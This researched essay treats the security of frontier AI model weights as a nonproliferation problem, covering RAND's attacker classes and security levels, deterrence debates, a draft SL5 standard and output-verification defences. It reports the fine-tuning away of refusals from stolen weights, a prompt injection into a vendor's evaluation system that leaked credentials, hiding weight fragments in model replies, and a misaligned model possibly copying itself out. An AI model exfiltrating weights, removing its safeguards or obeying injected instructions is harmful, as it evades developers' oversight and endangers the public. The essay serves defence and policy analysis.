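# Protecting frontier AI model weights from theft as a nonproliferation problem

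## What model weights are and how their protection is graded

A large trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code to run them. Anyone who copies the files that hold the weights has the model too. AI companies, governments and security researchers disagree about how well developers should protect the weights of frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time) and which thieves that protection should be able to stop.

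Part of that debate borrows from nuclear policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang treat guarding weights as a form of nonproliferation, which means keeping the means of mass destruction from spreading to more holders. They focus on keeping weights from terrorists. Other writers want protection that would also stop the strongest states, and some doubt that guarding weights achieves much. People in this debate usually measure protection on a five-level scale that Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND.

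### What a thief gets

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over a huge amount of text, until the model predicts well, so the weights hold what the model has learned.

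A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a few ordinary drives. To run the model, a computer has to hold the weights in the memory of its AI chips. A single server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for the whole model and a little over 100 gigabytes of working data. Training the model takes far more computing hardware. RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years for training OpenAI's GPT-4 (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To get even one thousand GPU-years in three months, a developer has to run 4,000 chips continuously.

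A stolen copy of a model's weights is identical to the original. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, equates access to the weights with having trained the model oneself, without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, which specifies the calculations that use the weights. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A single server can handle only a limited number of requests at once, so a thief who wants to run the model on the developer's scale still needs many chips.

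Ordinary customers have no access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, and the developer can log requests, filter them and close accounts. Someone who runs stolen weights on a private server avoids all of these controls.

Refusals, by contrast, are trained into the weights, so a stolen copy still declines dangerous requests. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how further training can remove these refusals while leaving the model's overall performance intact. It names LoRA, a method that needs little compute because it trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the paper appeared in May 2024, researchers had no safety training that could withstand this. A clever prompt may produce unsafe behaviour for a while, but, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, it does not give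 the attacker a fully unconstrained copy of the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the danger from stolen weights with that from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It adds that a stolen model might lack any mitigations. A thief also has no reputation, customers or regulator to worry about.

A developer has other secrets worth stealing, including its training data, code and methods. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they combine the results of all the costly inputs, and partly because they are easier to defend. A terabyte of weights is too large to memorise, and most people who use a model at work don't need to read the raw file, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture and many colleagues need to know it.

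### How control of fissile material works

Governments try to prevent nuclear proliferation mainly by controlling fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. This material is much easier to contain than knowledge of weapon design, because making it takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own on-site measurements, install seals and cameras in storage areas, and look for missing material. The agency counts in "significant quantities", set at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Export controls restrict the equipment for producing fissile material, and armed guards protect existing stocks.

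All this works because the material is scarce and countable. A stolen kilogram leaves a gap in the store, and the thief cannot turn it into two. The terabyte of weights resembles fissile material in that it costs a great deal to make and is small enough to carry off. But a thief who copies it leaves the developer's file where it was, so no stocktaking will reveal the loss, and one stolen copy can become a thousand in a day. (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves compare AI chips, not weights, to fissile material.)

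### Five classes of attacker

For their report, Nevo and colleagues read academic papers, government guidance and accounts of past breaches, and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security in national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations and two specialists in insider threats.

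With these experts, the researchers defined five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5. The classes rate operations rather than the organisations behind them, so a half-hearted attempt by a strong hacker group counts as a weak attack. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop operations of that class.

| Class | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
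|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; hacker groups on low-priority work | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
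| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

OC3 covers dissimilar attackers. A disgruntled researcher has little money and no team but may already have access to sensitive systems, while a criminal syndicate has money and a team but starts outside. Nevo and colleagues group them because stopping either takes about the same investment, although the measures needed overlap only in part. Terrorists also belong to this class. In RAND's terms, then, a developer who wants to keep weights from terrorists is aiming for SL3, and one who wants to keep them from a superpower's best effort, with a budget a thousand times larger, is aiming for SL5.

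The researchers then listed 38 routes by which an attacker could get at weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
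- human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or coercion of people

Experts scored each attack route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. A defence's place on the scale depends largely on these scores. It belongs to the lowest level whose attacker can feasibly use the route it guards against, meaning a score above 1. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for OC3, so programmes against insider threats first appear at SL3.

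These numbers are rough and rest on expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and where they disagreed, Nevo and colleagues settled on what they call a conceptual "center of mass". The experts agreed far more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about states. The report's summary puts the number of routes open to states but probably closed to everyone else at about a dozen, but its chapter on attack routes puts it at eight. The upper levels of the scale, which are the ones that matter to anyone worried about a superpower, are therefore less certain than the lower ones.

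### Five levels of protection

The levels are cumulative. SL1 is ordinary good practice: multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates, and the physical security of a commercial cloud provider's data centre. At SL2 a company applies standard protections everywhere and checks for gaps. The terabyte of weights stays on servers, not laptops, the company logs every sensitive interaction, and outsiders review the defences. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, whom RAND ranks among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

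SL3 adds insiders to the threats a company must defend against. The company keeps the weights in a few central places, cuts the number of people with access, and requires those who still have access to use the model through software that makes the file hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team attacks the system with inside knowledge of its design, and the system has two independent layers of security in case one fails.

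At SL4 the company no longer relies on software alone at the critical points. It isolates the store of weights, bans personal devices near it, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. This limit slows theft because the weights are such a large file. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about three months if the hardware lets out only one megabit per second, and someone may well notice in that time. The slower connection can still carry the model's answers, at about 125,000 characters of text a second. These rates are only illustrative, and a service with millions of users would need a much faster connection.

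RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. For SL5, Nevo and colleagues suggest physical limits on bandwidth, purpose-built hardware that holds the weights and outputs only the model's answers, and completely isolated networks for training and research. In 2024 they thought these measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Whether any company can reach SL5 is still disputed.

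*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture. This first draft, from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the frontier companies, would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, and any transfer too big for the enclave's narrow outgoing channel would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The buildings would follow many of the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets.

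Nevo and colleagues did not intend the levels as a standard, and the list of measures dates from 2024, but the scale remains the common reference. Thiergart and colleagues take their term and their attacker from it. RAND's own *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker classes and security levels unchanged and builds a parallel scale for protecting the methods and know-how behind AI models. Companies use RAND's original scale more loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose security levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's, a phrase the reviewers find vague. The developer adds that it means RAND's goals and principles, not the benchmarks. A company that reports a given level may therefore be naming the attacker it hopes to stop, without having taken every measure on RAND's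 list.

### The record of thefts

A 2024 RAND report found that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. It cites Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases, the developer had given the file to outsiders (approved researchers for Meta, an early customer for Mistral), and it spread from there without anyone having to break into the developer's own systems.

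As of December 2025, there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances" of outright theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights seems to have become public from then until early December 2026.

The nearest case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the first on October 6 and that investigators traced it to a financially motivated criminal group. On October 24, intruders reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider. Fireworks later said that, for a limited set of accounts, the first breach had "impacted" customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete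 models" (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026). A Taiwanese news summary, *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), takes "incomplete models" to mean unfinished weights. That is plausible, but "impacted" need not mean copied, and these were customers' unfinished models at a hosting company, not a frontier developer's best models.

The Fireworks case also suggests that the absence of a known breach is weak evidence that none occurred. According to 林, the company's first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, and a correction followed about a month later. States are better than criminals at hiding their attacks. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts its researchers spoke to said the vast majority of the highly resourced state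 attacks they knew of had never become public.

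## The case for guarding weights against terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe a rival state will hold back if it expects others to sabotage its AI projects. Terrorists may not care about threats, so the three want to keep dangerous capabilities away from them altogether, partly by guarding model weights. Hendrycks and his coauthors ask for security that would defeat a terrorist group or a disloyal employee, but they reject the goal of defeating a superpower.

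### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their theory of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A state that controlled such a system alone might invent weapons that neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Rivals would want to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and his coauthors expect them to threaten sabotage, and expect the threat to discourage bids for dominance.

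Later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered critics of the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They name "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, as an activity that would clearly justify sabotage, because the state that starts first might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Rivals could intervene because the data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, the chip supply chain is fragile, and security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". Under MAIM, the rival disables the project before it succeeds, rather than threatening to retaliate afterwards as in nuclear deterrence, and the threat works even if nobody could prove who carried it out.

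Terrorists fall outside this scheme, since they have no giant data centre to sabotage and some expect to die anyway. In a podcast interview with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that an AI's expert skill in virology would matter less to a superpower than the ability to find nuclear submarines or design a missile shield. He doubts that states would sabotage each other over that skill, but he thinks they have good reason to cooperate in keeping it from rogue actors. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, frontier developers and the British and American government institutes that assess AI risk now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

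### Three levers, three comparisons

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains three proposals for keeping AI capabilities from terrorists, and each borrows from a different part of weapons control.

Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are. Governments would monitor shipments, check inventories, stop smuggling and require chips that can report their location. The paper compares the role of chips in AI to that of enriched uranium in bombs. Both are physical objects that few plants can make, so officials can count and track them.

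*Superintelligence Strategy* places weights and other AI secrets under information security and compares them to weapons knowledge, such as a "cookbook" for making a bioweapon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the policy as guarding weights "like classified intelligence". Governments cannot rely on taking inventory to protect such secrets, so they limit who sees them and vet those people.

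AI security includes safeguards against misuse of the models themselves, similar to the screening DNA synthesis companies do to avoid making parts of a dangerous pathogen for a customer. These safeguards are still unreliable. In a pilot test that *Guardrails Under Test* describes, almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to people posing as terrorists. They also do little against a thief, who can train the refusals out of a stolen copy, which makes protecting the weights more important.

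The argument for secrecy rests on two more claims. The first is that nobody can recall weights once they are out. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, reaches the same conclusion and recommends that officials focus on prevention. The second is that rival powers share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, as they did with biological weapons.

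Frazier challenged the claim of shared interest by asking whether China might let capable AI reach militants in the Middle East to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought this unlikely for biological weapons, because a pathogen can evolve and China would be vulnerable too. He added that a model's advanced abilities are hard to separate, so a sponsor would find it hard to hand over some and withhold others. The reply is convincing for pathogens but weaker for hacking, because a sponsor can aim a hacking campaign at an enemy far more reliably than an epidemic, and states have long tolerated criminal hackers who attack their rivals.

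### Why the authors call superpower-proof security "implausible"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their case partly on how long SL5 would take. They cite RAND, which in a 2024 report called for heavy investment starting at once and expected SL5 to take about five years. They think a company that made such an effort would fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

Most of the burden of guarding weights against China would fall on staff. Hendrycks told Frazier that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading American companies. He said the Chinese government could put pressure on many of them through family in China or when they visit, though he did not accuse them of spying. To prevent this, a company might have to dismiss them, demand security clearances from everybody else, and move the work to a remote site or into secure rooms. Hendrycks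 expects it would lose much of its workforce. Even then, he said, a spy could learn a good deal by exploiting an undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging service, or in a few executives' iPhones.

The Manhattan Project offers some support for this pessimism. The US Army moved its bomb designers to an isolated site in New Mexico, censored their letters and restricted what they could tell one another. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. AI companies start from a much more open culture than the Manhattan Project had.

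The remaining reason is the risk of escalation. The paper describes an escalation ladder that runs from espionage and covert sabotage up to physical attacks on data centres, with the theft of a rival's weights as one rung. If a developer blocks theft and the other covert options, it argues, a frightened rival has only the violent ones left.

### What they would do

For companies, the paper recommends programmes to detect insider threats, the principle of least privilege (each employee gets only the access the job requires), staff vetting, and shared intelligence about attackers. These measures roughly correspond to SL3.

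For governments, they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist, but would leave other open-weight models alone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* contains a looser, national version of this ban, in which a government either prohibits the release of certain dangerous models or requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low.

A ban of this kind depends heavily on China. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so a rule that bound only American companies would miss much of the supply. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 with AI safety on the agenda (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). Without an agreement, a government has few tools that work once weights are published.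 *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

Schmidt has become less optimistic about both chip limits and open weights. In a talk reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), he said that limits on AI chips for China, which he had worked hard to bring about, were starting to fail. He also said he disliked China's promotion of open models because it puts the technology largely beyond anyone's control. Hendrycks has joined work on making released models safer, as a co-author of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

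### Does strong security make war more likely?

If a state moves its AI work to sealed sites that spies and hackers cannot penetrate, its rivals have to guess how close it is to superintelligence. If they guess that it is close, they may see no way to stop it short of bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI programme of its own, might prefer preventive war once it loses hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They say that a race between heavily hardened projects invites "panic and uncontrolled escalation".

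Hendrycks cites as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which the United States, Russia and other countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. The treaty is an awkward precedent for leaving weights exposed, because it only allowed states to observe each other's forces. It also proved fragile, as the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. For MAIM to work, a rival must be able to see a project and disable it, but the rival does not obviously need a copy of the model. Hendrycks names the power plant beside a data centre as a convenient target, and a developer could secure its weights without making that plant any less vulnerable.

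Security measures differ in how well they prevent theft without also blocking spying and sabotage. SL4's hardware limit on outgoing data slows a thief but does not hide the data centre's size or purpose. SL5's completely isolated research networks would shut out spies and saboteurs as well as thieves. The escalation argument therefore counts much more against parts of SL5 than against strong protection for the weights themselves.

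A successful theft could also be destabilising. *AI Emergency Preparedness* warns that the theft or leak of the weights of a model able to automate military research could start a destructive race between the United States and a foreign power. Hendrycks and Khoja's example implies that Russia might feel safer with a stolen copy of the best American model. But if Russia also had enough chips, it could then begin its own recursion, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

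It is also unclear whether the key players accept MAIM, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the scheme works only if they already do. Hendrycks conceded in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China talked in these terms. Six months later, he and Khoja wrote that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a military planner, but it isn't evidence that Beijing would show restraint. If Beijing does not accept the bargain, a company that leaves its weights within reach suffers the harm from theft and gets nothing in return.

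Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports this, finding that the risk of escalation also rises under a race. Hendrycks and Khoja propose making deterrence safer with clear warnings, agreed limits and, eventually, verification, including checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to something more stable. But if inspectors could confirm what a data centre was doing, rivals would have less need for lax security to find out. The argument against strong security is therefore most persuasive before such inspections exist, and it would weaken as they spread.

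### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A thief who copies weights, unlike one who steals uranium, leaves nothing missing for the owner to notice. This difference doesn't refute the paper, which compares weights to knowledge and chips to uranium, but it shows how much the paper's proposal depends on secrecy. Governments have contained fissile material far better than weapons knowledge, as the Fuchs case illustrates, so the paper's comparison puts weights in the category with the worse record.

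Model weights are easier to guard than a bomb design in one respect, because nobody can memorise them. But they are also more dangerous than a written recipe in one respect, because a capable model can help an unskilled user work out what went wrong.

The comparison between chips and uranium works well for making a frontier model but not for running a stolen one, since a single eight-chip server can be enough for that. At the price Hendrycks quotes, upwards of $30,000 a chip, eight chips cost about a quarter of a million dollars, well within the budget that RAND assumes for a well-resourced terrorist group. Such a group might also rent a server through a front company. A terrorist with stolen bomb blueprints still needs the same minimum quantity of uranium, whereas stolen weights cut the number of chips needed from thousands to eight. Chip tracking is therefore a poor fallback if the weights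 are stolen.

### When the thief is a state

A developer that stops at SL3 leaves its weights vulnerable to more than the superpowers, because the next class of attacker, OC4, includes many intelligence agencies. Any agency that stole the weights would have a complete copy and could guard it as well or as badly as it chose. The paper's advice on vetting and least privilege applies only to the original developer.

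A state that obtains stolen secrets may pass them on, as happened with nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch engineering firm, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and the network he later ran sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A state can also lose secrets through carelessness. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. About a month later the WannaCry worm, which used one of them, crippled computers in hospitals across England.

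The answer is again the great powers' shared interest, since a state that steals a model good at designing pathogens has every reason to keep it from terrorists. That gives a government reason not to hand over a copy deliberately, but it is less reassuring about leaks. The National Security Agency also had every reason to keep its tools secret, and they still leaked. The argument from shared interest also applies better to the United States and China than to the longer list of agencies in OC4. If several of those agencies hold copies, keeping the model from terrorists depends on the least careful of them.

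### Criminals with AI assistance

Security that stops terrorists but not states makes sense only while terrorists and criminals are much weaker attackers than states. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concludes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

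Some of its cases bear directly on the theft of large files. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, about the size of a trillion-weight model. In another intrusion from the same group of cases, attackers went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese-speaking espionage group whose members included two undergraduates automated the search for flaws in network equipment, which used to require scarce specialists. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown vulnerabilities in a month.

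One Russian-speaking criminal went after a frontier model, having previously attacked hotel booking and financial companies and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million over data from one victim. The hacker planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. These made the system disclose its credentials, including the vendor's keys for paid access to several companies' models. The hacker used the stolen keys to power further attacks, and then tried the same method on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. The hacker tried more than a dozen routes to it, and all of them failed.

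Anthropic says the hacker never got into its systems and that the stolen keys belonged to customers. The hacker wanted access to the model, which may not have meant its weights, and a customer's key does not give access to the weights. The case is therefore better evidence of motive and speed than of an ability to steal weights. It does show that a lone criminal can now run a campaign against a whole industry in less than a week, and that attackers can get in through AI companies' suppliers, whose security the companies do not fully control.

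States gain from the same tools. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it, so the most capable states may stay ahead. Even if they do, a fixed standard can become outdated, because SL3 has to stop whatever criminals and terrorists can do at the time, and RAND chose its measures for the attackers of 2024. If those groups now have abilities that RAND attributed only to states, a company that wants only to keep weights from terrorists may need some of the SL4 measures as well. It would then take on part of the burden of resisting states and face some of the objections that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise against doing so.

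## The case for guarding weights against the strongest states, and whether it can be done

A terrorist group would want a stolen model mainly for the weapons it could help make. People who want weights protected from superpowers worry more about a model that can do AI research, because a state that stole one could use it to build better models. They argue that stealing such a model would justify the largest operation a state can mount.

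### What an automated researcher is worth to a state

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, and they think rival states would have strong reasons to steal those models or stop the company from using them. The draft therefore covers tampering and sabotage as well as theft. Many of its defences would also hamper a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out of the company's systems.

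Such a model may be close. Anthropic's May 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap calls it plausible that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". The company's August Risk Report described signs of acceleration, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A commentary on the report, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives results from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved internally. Mythos 5, which the company offers to selected customers, scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

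Besides weights, AI companies hold other secrets that give foreign intelligence agencies a reason to break in. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

American developers often say they have to move fast to stay ahead of China. But Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the theft of an automated researcher would wipe out the American lead just when the companies needed it to do safety work. Harjas therefore thinks the United States should not let them build more capable frontier models until they can keep state hackers out. This probably overstates what a thief would gain. China could run a stolen model straight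 away, but AI research also needs chips for experiments, and American companies would keep part of their lead for as long as they had many more chips.

A lead also matters for promises to slow down. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead in building a model of this kind, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a theft could end the promise.

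An agreement between governments would have a similar weakness. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit automated AI research and let inspectors into each other's largest data centres. A third country, or an agency of either government, could steal one of the restricted models and run it at a site the inspectors did not know about. Each side would have to suspect the other of doing this. If no state could steal the weights, this worry would disappear, although a country might still train such a model in secret.

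### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strictest recommendations for the industry apply once AI can replace a developer's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or once automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. Every developer should then be able to argue that theft of its weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if the thieves were backed by a "top-tier" state. Anthropic expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

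SL4 is a level lower than one might expect, since RAND designed SL5 to protect against the top-priority operations of the strongest states. An exemption may partly explain the choice. Anthropic would have developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers that are outside any credible industry-wide safety regime, but actors inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If the United States and China both joined, developers could concentrate on less capable states, and SL4 might be enough. Without such a regime, developers would still have to defend against the strongest states, and SL4 looks too weak for that. The exemption also assumes that members would not spy on each other, though governments spy even on their allies.

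Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 on its own. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protection while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It has more modest plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for spies and other threats. It also promises that if all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will match them and delay its own models until it does.

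The company used to worry less about theft. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current security standard, ASL-3, to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the danger from a model able to do junior researchers' work came mostly from sabotage by the model itself. The 2026 recommendation concerns a much more capable model.

### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force, founded in March 2025, that wants frontier companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company could wait to adopt SL5, but should be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The task force's first draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It assumes an attacker in RAND's strongest class, OC5.

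The weight enclaves sit inside a larger isolated network, where researchers keep their code and experiments. That network may cover several sites if two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The enclaves contain every system that handles the weights directly, whether to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. The signed-code rule means that a researcher cannot simply write a program that reads the weights and sends them elsewhere. AI systems run research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves.

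The chips need protection too. In the draft, data stays encrypted until it is inside the AI chip, and the chip can refuse its host computer access. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this protection, and commercial designs are not built to resist an attacker who can physically handle the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that thieves could combine several permitted operations to extract data. They want AI companies to approach chip makers now because new security features take years to develop.

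Employees would fall into five grades, with stricter vetting and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights. For the highest grades, investigators would interview candidates and their references. Only people with the top grade could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they would have to work there in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a superpower's spies, or whether it would need classified government contracts or new legal powers.

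Two of the other open questions are technical. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, and long-distance links may not be secure against a state, however many encryption devices protect them. If the links are unsafe, a company that trains a model across several data centres would have to carry large updates between them on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, and training that way might not be feasible.

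### How long a theft would take

The enclave's narrow outgoing channel is the last defence. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model takes 10 million seconds to copy, or about 116 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection throughout. The thief could cut this to 58 days by storing each weight in half a byte rather than one, which usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. If ten enclaves each held a copy and had their own connection, the thief could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 12 days, or about six with the smaller file. The developer therefore has to limit the combined traffic from all copies.

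Anthropic already uses a looser version. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" limits on outgoing data, which help the company's security systems detect and block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expects to tighten these limits over time.

A strict limit on outgoing data is hard to combine with a public service. If a token is four characters and each user receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second is enough for 500 people at once. That limit lets out less than nine gigabytes a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a developer that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, more than a hundred times as much.

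The limit would also constrain automated research. If AI researchers work outside the enclave and each draws 50 tokens a second from the model inside it, 500 of them would fill the connection, or a few times that number if the company compresses the text. An enclave would suit a model like Model 2, which Anthropic does not intend to release, better than one with millions of users. A developer that also sells access to its best model has to keep copies of the weights on servers with much faster connections, and a thief would target those copies.

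### Checking the model's answers

For these faster connections, Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's replies. They assume that attackers control the server that runs the model and are hiding pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. There are many natural ways to word an answer, so the choice of words can carry a message that no reader would notice.

Their defence relies on how the server picks each token from the probabilities that the model calculates. The server uses random-looking numbers, which a formula generates from a known starting value called the seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed should therefore get almost exactly the same text. A second, isolated server repeats the calculation and compares the results. If an attacker has changed a word to encode part of the weights, it will not match the word that the seed produces.

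The match is imperfect because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely each token is given this normal variation. An attacker can still hide data in the choices between almost equally likely tokens, but much less of it. Checking an answer also takes less compute than writing it, since the second server can process the finished answer all at once, typically three to ten times faster than the first server produced it.

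The paper tests the method on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of the Chinese model Qwen, less than 0.5% of the outgoing data could carry stolen information. If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief could take at most five gigabytes of that, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the model might no longer be worth stealing. The paper gives inconsistent rates for false alarms, one in a hundred in one place and one in ten thousand in another. The difference matters to a large service because its staff would have to follow up the alarms.

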